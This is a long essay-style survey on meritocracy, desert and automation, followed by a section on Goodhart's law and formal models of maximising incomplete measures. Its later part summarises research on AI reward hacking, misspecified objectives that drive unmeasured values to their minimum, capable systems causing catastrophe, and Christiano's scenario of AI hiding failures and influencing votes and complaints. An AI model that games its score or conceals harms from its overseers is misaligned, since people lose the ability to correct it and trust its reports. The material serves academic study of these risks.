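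Rawls argued that a society can't justify its pay rules by saying that talented people deserved more before any rules existed. He thought the rules should allow inequalities only when these improve the position of the worst off. On his view, employers must still keep their promises, so if a contract offers Ana a bonus for meeting a target and she meets it, she is entitled to the bonus.

Robert Nozick answered that a person can deserve something without also deserving everything that made it possible. This seems right about praise. A neighbour who returns a lost wallet deserves thanks, even though she did nothing to deserve honest parents. It is less convincing about a salary of ten million, where we have to decide how much someone should get and who will go without as a result.

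Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, defends merit more fully. He starts from the principle that people ought to get what they deserve. The fastest runner normally deserves the medal, but her claim weakens if somebody hobbled the others before the start. He argues that people can likewise deserve economic rewards only when they have equal opportunity.

This would require large changes. In his meritocracy, all children receive roughly equal health care, education and social support, and nobody gets a head start from inherited wealth. The government would tax inheritances and prohibit nepotism in private firms. Employers would have to ignore everything irrelevant to doing the job well, including race, sex and family connections.

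Under a merit system, income would depend on what each person contributes through ability and diligence. Mulligan contrasts Steve Jobs with Stan O'Neal, who left the investment bank Merrill Lynch with $162 million after the bank posted the worst quarterly loss in its history. He objects that Rawls would have to approve of enriching incompetent bankers if this helped the least advantaged. A follower of Rawls can answer that it would hardly ever help them. But many people will agree with Mulligan that O'Neal's record was a reason against the payment, whatever its effects on anyone else.

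Mulligan therefore criticises existing societies too. He cites the intergenerational elasticity of earnings, which he puts at about 0.6 in the United States, although estimates vary, and at 0.2 in Canada, Finland and Denmark. At 0.6, if one family earns 10 per cent more than another, its children will earn about 6 per cent more on average. He would expect a figure near zero in a meritocracy, apart from the effect of useful traits that children inherit genetically. However, a low figure wouldn't prove that a country rewards merit, since a country that handed out jobs by lottery would also have a figure of zero.

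All this is a strong reply to people who regard merit as a polite name for privilege. It doesn't answer Young's objection, because his imaginary society had already dealt with privilege. Equal schooling doesn't resolve Rawls's point about talent either, since some children will learn faster than others in the same classroom.

*Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?* (Napoletano, 2023) explains how Mulligan used an idea from the philosopher Saul Kripke to answer the objection that talent is a matter of luck. Kripke argued that nobody could have come from a different sperm and egg. If genes determine innate talent, then Ana couldn't have existed without her talent for numbers. But something is a matter of luck only if it could have been otherwise. So Ana isn't lucky to have her talent, and in a society with equal opportunity, what she achieves by developing it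 isn't luck either.

Napoletano accepts the claim about origins for the sake of argument. He also accepts that Mulligan's system would remove several kinds of luck. The system would reward the quality of people's economic decisions, so a foolish investment that happened to pay off would earn its owner no credit. It would also exclude economic rents, which are payments beyond what is needed to keep a person or resource in productive use. Someone who earns a huge salary only because few others have the same skill is collecting a rent.

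Luck still matters a great deal, because the value of a talent depends on other people. After the television series *The Queen's Gambit* made chess fashionable, top players could earn far more by playing online, although they had not improved. On Mulligan's view, the second-best musician in a country would deserve more if the best had never been born. Technology matters too, since people with poor eyesight can do most jobs in a society that has glasses. Even if Ana could not have lacked her talent, she could easily have lived somewhere with no use for it.

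Napoletano's deeper objection is that people deserve something on the basis of a quality only to the extent that they are responsible for having it, and nobody is responsible for their genes. Even if Ana couldn't have been different, it doesn't follow that she deserves anything for her genes, because a triangle couldn't have had four sides and yet deserves no credit for having three.

This rejoinder seems to succeed against the argument from Kripke. A meritocrat can still say that Ana is responsible for what she did with her talent, such as spending years learning the trade. On that view she deserves some of her income, but nobody knows how much of it reflects her choices and how much reflects her gifts and her customers' tastes. Brouwer reports a continuing debate over whether merit alone can determine a just pay scale or must be combined with other principles.

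Cal's situation is also difficult for meritocracy, which Brouwer calls a "starting-gate view" because most of its defenders want the government to equalise opportunities for children and young people but not for older adults. If Cal had a good start in life and fell ill at forty, he has already had the opportunities he was promised, and he has no output to base a claim on. Some philosophers therefore treat merit as one part of justice alongside need and equality. This is probably the most defensible form of the view, and it allows Cal some of the helper's time, but anyone who holds it accepts that a society shouldn't distribute everything by merit.

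### Merit for what?

Amartya Sen made a more basic criticism in his essay *Merit and Justice* (2000), where he wrote that the idea of meritocracy "may have many virtues, but clarity is not one of them". He argued that societies usually reward actions for helping to bring about results they value. An action then has merit only relative to a view of what a good society is, so people have to settle that view before they can measure merit.

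Suppose Ana's town wants more output. Her hours behind the counter then have a great deal of merit, and her visit to Cal has none. If the town wants fewer lonely people, the visit may be the most meritorious thing anyone does all week. If it also wants less inequality, an action has less merit when it makes the rich richer. Someone who opposes a tax on high incomes because it interferes with rewarding merit has therefore assumed that equality isn't one of society's goals, which is the point in dispute.

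Sen also warned against treating merit as a property of people when the reason for rewarding it is what they do. A health service may pay surgeons well to get more operations done, but this doesn't show that surgeons are better people than hospital porters.

Meritocrats can reply that merit is less flexible than Sen suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Daryl and John, who have applied for the same factory job. Daryl is faster, more careful and easier to work with, but the other workers are racists, and their hostility would reduce his output below John's. If merit were whatever serves the employer's goal, Daryl's race would count against his merit. But most people would say Daryl is the better worker and his colleagues are the problem.

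The example does show that being good at a job is different from being useful to an employer. But a job in a widget factory already has a purpose, which determines what being good at it involves. A whole society has no such purpose until people agree on one, so Sen's criticism still mostly applies to rules that distribute income or standing by merit in general. It also applies to software that scores citizens by merit. Its engineers can't find out what merit is by collecting more data, because somebody has to tell them what the score is for.

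### Pride, humiliation and equal standing

Michael Sandel applied Young's story to the present in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). He argued that people who succeed in a meritocracy come to believe they did it all themselves, so they feel little gratitude or obligation to others. Those who fail are encouraged to blame only themselves. Sandel thought that the resulting humiliation damages social cohesion and helps to explain the rise of populist movements.

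On this account, making the competition fairer could make the humiliation worse. A man who loses a promotion to the manager's nephew can be angry at the manager, but he may feel ashamed if he loses it after a fair test. Mulligan, however, argues that meritocracy minimises resentment. Both may be right, because a reform could reduce resentment while increasing shame. Sandel's explanation of populism is more doubtful, because a philosophical argument can't separate the effects of humiliation from those of other possible causes, such as factory closures, immigration and stagnant wages.

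In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argued that equality matters because it allows people to live together without some of them dominating or looking down on the rest. She mainly criticised egalitarians who wanted the state to compensate people for bad luck, including a lack of talent. She imagined the letters that such a state would send with its cheques, telling recipients that they were too untalented for anyone to want what they could produce. Cal might feel worse after receiving such a letter, even if the allowance was generous.

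Anderson also doubted that anyone can say exactly how much each person produces. In a passage that Napoletano quotes, she calls crediting specific pieces of output to specific individuals "an arbitrary cut in the causal web". Ana's takings depend on the road outside her shop, the wholesaler's drivers and the teachers who taught her customers to read a price list. An economist might answer that firms constantly estimate what an extra worker adds, and could hardly set wages otherwise. But such an estimate takes everyone else's work as given, so it doesn't measure what Ana would produce alone.

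Sandel suggested that famous universities should choose by lottery among all applicants who can do the work, which would remind the winners that they were lucky. He also wanted to shift taxes from wages towards financial speculation, and to give ordinary jobs more respect. If Anderson is right about what equality requires, these remedies are incomplete. An admissions lottery would not help a warehouse worker whose supervisor can refuse him a toilet break, and honouring people for useful work leaves out Cal, who sells nothing. Anderson's approach would give people secure claims that don't depend on anyone's admiration, such as protection from arbitrary treatment at work and care when they are ill. Sandel could answer that a person with all these rights may still feel despised, and that laws can do little about that.

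### Choosing a surgeon

The case against distributing by merit still allows hospitals to choose surgeons by skill. Sandel says he wants a competent dentist and plumber. Suppose two surgeons apply for a post that involves 200 operations a year, and 2 per cent of patients would die with one and 5 per cent with the other. Hiring the less skilled surgeon would mean ten deaths a year instead of four.

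Those six lives are enough to justify hiring the better surgeon, whether or not she deserves her steady hands. So where competence matters, a society can base hiring on the interests of the people who depend on the work instead of on what candidates deserve. Brouwer gives a similar argument for meritocracy, that everyone benefits when competent people hold important positions. Critics can accept that argument about jobs and still reject the further claim that the winners are entitled to whatever the market will pay them.

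Putting patients first also limits how much selection is worthwhile. If a hospital needs to pay a certain salary to attract good surgeons, patients have reason to support that salary but not a higher one. And once all of a medical school's applicants are good enough to become safe doctors, small differences in their exam marks may be a poor guide to how they will treat patients. For decades, the Netherlands admitted many of its medical students by a lottery that gave applicants with higher school grades better odds.

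Meritocrats can point to cases in which a concern for results seems to give the wrong answer. In a town where many patients are so prejudiced that they put off treatment when the surgeon is black, a less skilled white surgeon might save more lives. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that if a doctor's black skin helps him to do a particular medical job better, it counts as merit. He later withdrew this, saying that such a trait might be a reason to choose someone without being a merit. Mulligan would insist on hiring the more skilled surgeon, because race has nothing to do with surgical merit. Turning the black surgeon away to suit his neighbours' contempt would also violate Anderson's principle of equal standing, so one can object without believing in economic desert. On either view, some patients may be worse off, and the number would matter to a utilitarian.

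### When machines out-produce people

If patients' interests are the reason for choosing skilled surgeons, they are also a reason to let a machine operate once it is safer than any human. The same reasoning applies to bookkeeping, repairs and other work that people value mainly for its results. A society that fills jobs by competence could then have very few jobs left for people, and one that pays people by output could leave most of them with little.

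How little people earn when a machine outproduces them depends on prices. Suppose Ana makes 30 units of goods an hour and Ben 20, so Ana produces 60 per cent of the total. Then a machine arrives that makes 950 units an hour. Ana's share falls to 3 per cent and Ben's to 2, but neither is poorer yet, because each can still sell as much as before at the same price. They become poorer when the machine's owner cuts the price to a tenth. An hour of Ana's work then earns her a tenth of what it did, although she is as skilled and hard-working as before. The machine's goods are cheaper for her too, but her rent hasn't fallen.

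Defenders of markets would expect Ana to move to work that machines do less well, as displaced workers have often done before. This reply weakens as fewer kinds of such work remain. They can also say, truthfully, that cheaper goods benefit everyone, including Cal, but this doesn't help people who have almost nothing to spend.

It is unclear who would deserve the other 950 units. The machine can't deserve anything if desert requires responsibility. Its owner deserves something for building it or choosing to invest, but on Mulligan's principles an owner has no claim to economic rents. If nobody deserves the rest, desert gives no reason to leave it with the owner or give it to anyone else. A meritocrat could welcome this, since the government could then share out the surplus by need without taking anything that anyone had earned. In a highly automated economy, though, that would mean distributing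 most income on grounds other than merit.

The policy analyst Bruenig (2026), in *Three More Thoughts on AI*, thinks that AI might also discredit the idea of merit. When much production depended on muscle, strong people had what we now call merit. Machines took over much of that work, and intelligence became the quality that pays. For a few dollars, AI systems can already do some coding tasks that used to earn programmers large sums. If this spreads, cleverness could become no more economically valuable than the ability to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head. People would then find it harder to believe that the clever deserve twenty times as much as everyone else. Bruenig finds this prospect thrilling, but thinks people might find another quality to rank each other by.

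In *The New Cognitive Aristocracy*, Hedoin expects something closer to the opposite. He describes a plausible future in which most people gradually lose the ability to read and think well, while a minority get better at both. Bruenig's essay gives a reason to take this seriously, since he predicts that curious people will use AI as a patient tutor and others will use it to avoid learning. The two forecasts are compatible, because the gap in ability could widen even as employers become willing to pay less for ability.

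Esteem might then depend less on pay. Chess is an encouraging example of how human skill can keep its value to other people after machines surpass it. Computers had been beating the best human players for more than twenty years when *The Queen's Gambit* appeared, and people still wanted to watch humans play. But audiences follow only a few players, and Ana would not find a paying audience for doing her accounts by hand.

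The objection about standing would then apply to most people, not only to a housebound neighbour. If the market price of Ana's and Ben's work falls far enough, they will be in much the same position as Cal, and a society that judges people by output will think little of all three. Pope Leo XIV's claim that a person's value doesn't depend on achievement matters most here. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See released it ten days later. The National Catholic Register's *Full Text of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026) places it in a tradition of papal social teaching that goes back to *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on the condition of workers.

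In Catholic teaching, people have equal worth because God created them in his image, so no test could reveal that someone has less of it, and no government could take it away. Noticias Urbanas' *El acceso al trabajo debe seguir siendo un objetivo de las políticas* reports a speech at the Catholic University of Argentina in which Leo said that no work is small in the eyes of God, because its greatness lies in the love a person puts into it. A reader who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept either claim on these grounds.

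The conclusion about worth doesn't depend on religious premises, however. Kant's account of dignity supports much the same view. A more practical argument is that everyone begins life unable to produce anything and many people end it that way, so everyone has an interest in living among people who don't measure worth by output. This practical argument offers less security than the religious one. If equal standing rests on people's interests or agreement, those who own the machines and expect to be well cared for in old age might decide they no longer need it.

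Leo's claims about work are partly empirical, so secular readers can test them. He calls work "a requirement of the human condition" and warns that enforced idleness would leave people without responsibility or daily tasks and impoverish their culture. The New Republic's *Pope Leo’s Vital Message About Work in the Age of AI* agrees on largely non-religious grounds, noting that many people rich enough to stop working continue because work gives their lives meaning. That is suggestive, but rich people can choose work they like. A better test would be to follow people who lose their jobs but keep their incomes, and see whether they miss the work itself.

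Leo said in Argentina that depriving someone of work gravely wounds their dignity. This is consistent with the view that worth doesn't depend on achievement if the wound is an insult to a standing that the person keeps, in the way that a false accusation wrongs an innocent man without making him guilty. On that reading, a society that shuts Ana out of work she could do has wronged her, and Cal has lost none of his worth by being too ill to work.

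Policies based on the dignity of work could still go wrong. Bruenig imagines a future in which machines have made most labour unnecessary but people still believe that income must be earned, so everyone has to turn up to what is in effect a pretend job, even those who would happily do something else. The New Republic says the American left already distrusts the phrase "dignity of work" because it sounds like an excuse for making sick and poor people work for their health care and food stamps. Leo asked for access to work for everyone to remain a priority of public policy, which would oblige a government to help Ana find something useful to do. But his premise is that people have worth before they do any work, so a government can't use that worth to justify withdrawing help from Cal because he doesn't work.

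## Formal models: what happens when an incomplete measure is maximised

The arguments about welfare and merit mostly assumed that the allocator's figures were correct. Real allocators work from proxies, such as the mood questionnaire that did not record Ben's friendship with the helper. Economists and computer scientists have modelled what happens when someone maximises such a proxy. Their results range from unlimited loss to no harm, depending on their assumptions about what the proxy leaves out.

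### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody relies on them to control events. For example, the money supply might predict inflation well until a central bank starts setting targets for the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the broader version of Goodhart's law, which covers any measure that becomes a target.

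*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which maximising an imperfect measure can go wrong. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, where scores contain some luck or error and the highest scorers have had more than their share of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If luck accounts for half the variation in a bell-shaped set of scores, someone who scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but the top scorer is still the best bet, and an allocator can expect less of them than their score suggests.

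Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so it is least accurate in the worst storms. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. The usual example, which may be a legend, is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

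The remedies also differ. More data would help with the wind gauge but wouldn't stop the cobra breeders, who would respond to whatever the officials counted next.

### A carer with eight hours

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard economic model of a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. They were thinking of a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

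Suppose a home carer divides eight hours between visits, which her employer counts, and comfort, such as sitting with a frightened client, which nobody counts. If she spends x hours on visits and y on comfort, the value of her day is 2√x + 2√y. The square roots mean that the first hour of either does more good than the fifth. Four hours on each gives a value of 4 + 4 = 8. If she spends all eight hours on visits, the count doubles but the value falls to 2√8, or about 5.7.

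The damage is uneven. A carer who spends only one hour on visits produces a value of 7.3, so a push for more visits would help her clients at first. Going from four hours of visits to seven lowers the value by only 0.7, whereas giving up the last hour of comfort lowers it by 1.6. An employer who pressed for more visits might therefore see little harm for quite a while.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured work, and the worker weighs her pay against the burden of her effort. If there were only one task, the main reason to keep the bonus small would be that a cautious worker dislikes having her pay depend partly on luck. With a second, unmeasured task, the employer must also reduce the bonus to account for the unmeasured work it displaces. When the count is exact, the best bonus is B₁ − dB₂, where B₁ is the value of one more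 unit of the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured task, and d is how much of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one.

Say an extra hour of visits is worth £20 to the employer and an extra hour of comfort is worth £30. If each extra hour of visits displaces half an hour of comfort, the best bonus for that hour is £20 − £15, or £5. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best bonus is minus £2.50, so the employer should discourage extra visits. Economists call such tasks substitutes, which *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines as tasks where effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. With complements, effort on one task makes the other easier. If each extra hour of visits led to 20 more minutes of comfort, the best bonus would rise to £30.

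Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when the best contract has no bonus. They assume that a worker will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides it, so the carer will split her day evenly if asked. A bonus of a penny a visit then gives her a reason to spend every hour on visits. If the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. The carer's visits still have some value without comfort, but a bonus would have to induce her to do 16 hours of visits to match the value of eight hours split evenly.

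They use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. A builder in a hurry might skimp on details the owner can't check. They also suggest giving the countable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That might work for a school that can teach spelling and essay writing at different times of day, but it is harder when comfort comes from how the carer behaves during a visit.

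There is some evidence that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite American fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and has reason to protect it, but a manager on commission might let the restaurant run down. Other explanations are possible, but if this one is right, sensible employers already avoid pushing an incomplete measure too hard, and the model is better read as advice to them than as a prediction of harm.

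### How much a worker cares

A carer who likes her clients won't abandon them for a penny a visit. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this kind of motivation in a version of the model applied to AI systems. Their agent gives some weight to its score and the rest to what its designers want. They prove that if effort is limited and the evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about, the agent will put too little effort into the uncovered ones. They conclude that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores highly without doing what its designers wanted, follows from the structure of evaluation and that patches can't eliminate it.

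The proof doesn't give the size of the loss. The results below come from applying the paper's formula to the carer, assuming the score values visits correctly but ignores comfort.

| Weight she gives the score | Hours on visits | Hours on comfort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.00 |
| 20 per cent | 4.9 | 3.1 | 7.95 |
| 50 per cent | 6.4 | 1.6 | 7.59 |
| 90 per cent | 7.9 | 0.1 | 6.19 |
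| All | 8.0 | 0.0 | 5.66 |

A carer who gives the score half the weight loses about 5 per cent of the value. Even if the distortion is inevitable, it may be tolerable, provided the worker or the machine has largely adopted the real goal. The loss is also relative to a perfect division of effort, which few workplaces achieve without any measurement.

Wang and Huang's second result concerns AI systems that use many tools. Each pair of tools can go wrong together, so if every pair matters, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to check, ten for the tools and 45 for the pairs. A hundred tools create at least 5,050. Evaluators who can make five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. This count doesn't measure how much each gap matters, and a single check of the finished work could catch faults in many pairs at once. Still, it is a reason to expect evaluation to fall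 behind as systems take on more complicated jobs.

### An objective with something missing

In the carer's case, the worst possible result is 5.7. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when the loss has no limit. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum level. The robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

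Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The robot lowers the missing attributes only because doing so frees resources without reducing its score.

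The second theorem is that a robot that keeps raising its score will eventually push the person's total utility below any chosen level, however low. Among the possible states that meet this level, one has the highest score on the robot's objective. From there, the robot can again trade a little of a missing attribute for a little more of a measured one. The new state scores higher than any state that meets the level, so it and every state with a still higher score must fall below the level.

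This proof needs two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there is. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to get bad enough. Adding more items to the objective, as the makers of flourishing indices do, doesn't avoid the result if anything that matters is still missing.

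Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of these four quantities. Because attention is limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The platform's objective includes only revenue and engagement. With illustrative starting values, the platform goes through these stages.

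| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Someone who checked midway would find that both the score and the total had risen, and would have good reason to continue. The loss stops at 14.1 because nothing in this example can fall below zero. The theorem's unlimited loss requires that something missing from the objective can keep getting worse, as a community's well-being might if indifference turned into open hatred.

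Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective doesn't mention. If a carer spends three hours on visits, three on comfort and two waiting for instructions, her employer could protect the three hours of comfort and then ask for as many visits as possible. Visits would rise to five hours, and the value of her day would rise from 6.9 to 7.9. But this works only if the employer can tell when comfort is shrinking. They accept that this would be hard for a robot facing a long and unknown list of attributes.

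Their other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each stage, people include the attributes where a little more would do the most good, and they revise the list before the robot has gone too far. When the carer is spending one hour on visits and seven on comfort, a little more time on visits does over twice as much good as the same time on comfort, so her employer should reward visits until the hours are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can make steady gains this way if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. They also show that combining the two remedies can produce the best possible outcome. All of this assumes that people notice what is getting worse and can still change the robot's instructions.

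### When errors take over

A measure can also cover everything that matters and still be wrong some of the time. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error, and finds that the danger of maximising it depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose a council scores 10,000 applicants for home help, whose real needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The scores match their needs, except that clerks have mistakenly added 1,000 points to ten random scores. If the council helps the 500 highest scorers, their average need is about 97, because only ten of them are there by mistake. If it has money for just ten people, it will choose the ten with the wrong scores, whose average need is about 50, the same as if it had picked applicants at random.

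El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection on a measure becomes useless, from a strong one, under which it becomes harmful. When errors have heavy tails, they estimate that a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal can safely select the top 49 per cent of candidates, but no smaller group. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. When errors follow a bell curve, their approximation implies that a correlation of 0.99 would be enough to select one candidate in 50 billion.

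According to the summary of this work in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), maximising a measure is still useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the measurement error. If a few health programmes do a thousand times more good than the typical one, and the errors in measuring them are modest, the programmes that score highest are the best ones.

The results so far assume that errors are unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When the goal and the errors both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the errors do, they find "benign Goodhart", in which the measure stops distinguishing between the very best options but pushing it higher still improves the outcome. They also construct a case where large errors occur where the goal is low, so maximising the measure drives the goal towards its minimum.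 The council would be in that position if its ten inflated scores came from fraudsters who needed no help.

So a ministry would need to know how its errors are distributed before it could tell which result applied, and a high overall correlation between the measure and the goal wouldn't show that. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulations, a recommendation system's designers underestimated how easily users get hooked. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version scored over 56,000 on the goal, but the version with the highest measured score got 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say the simulation is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice, but they think software that changes its users' habits is especially likely to produce heavy-tailed errors.

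### Very capable systems

Large errors in an objective do little damage until someone finds and exploits them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore argue that an AI system's competence is what makes it catastrophic. They study fixed objectives that judge a system only by outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A system acting at random is safe because doing much harm takes skill. In their example, a random program running an electricity grid would struggle even to get a change accepted.

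They also prove that limiting a system's abilities by the right amount makes it useful as well as safe. This fits the platform example, where total value was highest midway. Much of their conclusion depends on the assumption that an arbitrary goal pursued with enormous skill would destroy nearly everything people value. That may be true of a superintelligent machine, but it doesn't describe institutions such as a tax office well. The result does bear on Hare's archangel, who needed no rules because it knew everything. Even an archangel that knew everything about the world would be very dangerous in government if it used a faulty questionnaire to decide what to maximise.

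Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that nobody could write down a complete objective. Even someone choosing a product may care about its price, safety, beauty and sustainability, with no exact way to score or weigh them. But he thinks language models partly avoid the problem, because they absorb unstated human values from their training text. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, including one learned from people's choices. Both could be right, because a model might have a good general sense of what people value and still go wrong if its makers train it hard enough on a narrower score.

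### Christiano's scenario

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to a whole society in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that somebody can measure quickly, because a system can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. It can find the message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can achieve easily measured goals and how well they can achieve other goals.

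In his scenario, institutions use AI to pursue proxies that work well for a while. Police forces reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Companies increase their profits, increasingly by manipulating customers. People notice some of this and improve the measures. But the system gradually becomes too complicated for them to understand, and they start judging the improvements by measurable results too. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that tries to slow down falls behind its rivals.

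The economist Robin Hanson objected the same year that research on employers and their agents gives little reason to expect much larger losses when the agents are more capable. People hire lawyers and surgeons who know far more than they do, and usually gain from it. As Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson noted in a 2020 review, the models in that research seldom include an agent far more capable than its employer, so the research is weak evidence for either side.

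Others may doubt that people would become so unaware of how their own lives are going. A client who sits alone all day knows it, whatever the chart shows, and she can tell her relatives, vote and perhaps contact a local newspaper. Christiano replies that AI systems would try to influence these channels too, since reported satisfaction and votes can also be measured. AI could also make some neglected things easier to measure, for example by reading every complaint from clients.

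The scenario is hard to test because we would expect good figures whether society was doing well or deceiving itself. Independent checks would help. If the police record fewer burglaries but as many households as before report break-ins in a survey, the police figures have improved without any fall in burglary. Christiano offers a forecast, not a theorem, and its least certain step is that people would become unable to make such checks and act on them.

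### Competition and correction

The theorems hold only under certain assumptions, and no proof can show that a real benefits office or warehouse meets them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that Goodhart's law doesn't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, and recommends testing a proxy under the pressures it will face in use. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that earlier work on Goodhart's law didn't directly address which models are informative about the most extreme cases. For societies managed by metrics, the most important assumptions are that the measured and unmeasured things compete for resources and that nobody corrects the measure.

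Visits and comfort may compete less for the carer's time than they appear to. Suppose she talks to clients while she works, so that each hour of visits also provides half an hour's worth of comfort. Splitting her eight hours evenly between the two is now worth 8.9, and spending them all on visits is worth 9.7, the most she can achieve. Her employer would therefore get the best result by maximising the number of visits, even though comfort still isn't counted.

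In *Incentives Work: Getting Teachers to Come to School* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan report an experiment in village schools in India. Teachers in a randomly chosen group of schools had to prove their attendance with cameras, and their pay depended on the number of days they came. Absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools. Although attendance leaves out everything a teacher does in class, children's test scores also rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Attendance and teaching were complements, because teachers can't teach while they are absent. The same scheme would achieve much less in a school where the teachers already came every day.

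An employer can also correct the problem without a complete measure of comfort. One who can count only visits could stop paying a bonus for them after the fifth hour. On Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumptions, the carer would then willingly spend the other three hours on comfort, producing a value of 7.9 out of a possible 8. But somebody has to know roughly where to set the limit and have the authority to impose it. A manager whose own bonus depends on total visits has a reason to raise the limit, and the clients who would object may have no say.

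Each model also keeps people's wishes fixed. The carer who stops comforting people to earn a bonus still knows that comfort matters, and she would start again if the bonus ended. But if years of counting visits changed what she cared about, which philosophers call value capture, she might not start again even without the bonus.

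## Experiments on people: fines, scores and automated judgement

A bonus for visits could stop a carer from comforting her clients, even after the bonus ended. The payment might crowd out her kindness by making comfort feel like unpaid work, or value capture might leave her believing that a good day is one with many visits. So one good test of an incentive is to end it and see what people do.

### Values off the rack

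In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who both wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three they had a number for.

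He defines value capture as occurring when someone with rich or still developing values meets a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. An example is an academic who still says she cares about truth but judges each of her articles by how often other people cite it. The definition doesn't cover a person who counts steps to get fitter, checks after a few months whether her body feels any better, and stops counting if it doesn't.

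People often choose this, as when they buy step counters in order to walk more, but Nguyen argues that it harms them because the values fit badly. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find out what to care about by living with a goal for a while and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs instead, and came home rested and happy. Someone who adopts an institution's number as it stands gives up this kind of adjustment.

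He thinks a better number wouldn't help much, because large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere and that auditors can check. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller where the soil was good, and only local people could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it more easily, but it might not be enough to feed a family.

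Defenders of measurement can answer that the distant official has good reasons for wanting land measured in acres. If local people decide how big a hide is, they can give their relatives larger ones. Shared measures let outsiders check what insiders are doing. A family can compare death rates at two hospitals without knowing any of the doctors, and a minister can find out that one district's schools are failing its children. Without such figures, large institutions would be accountable mainly to people who already knew how they worked.

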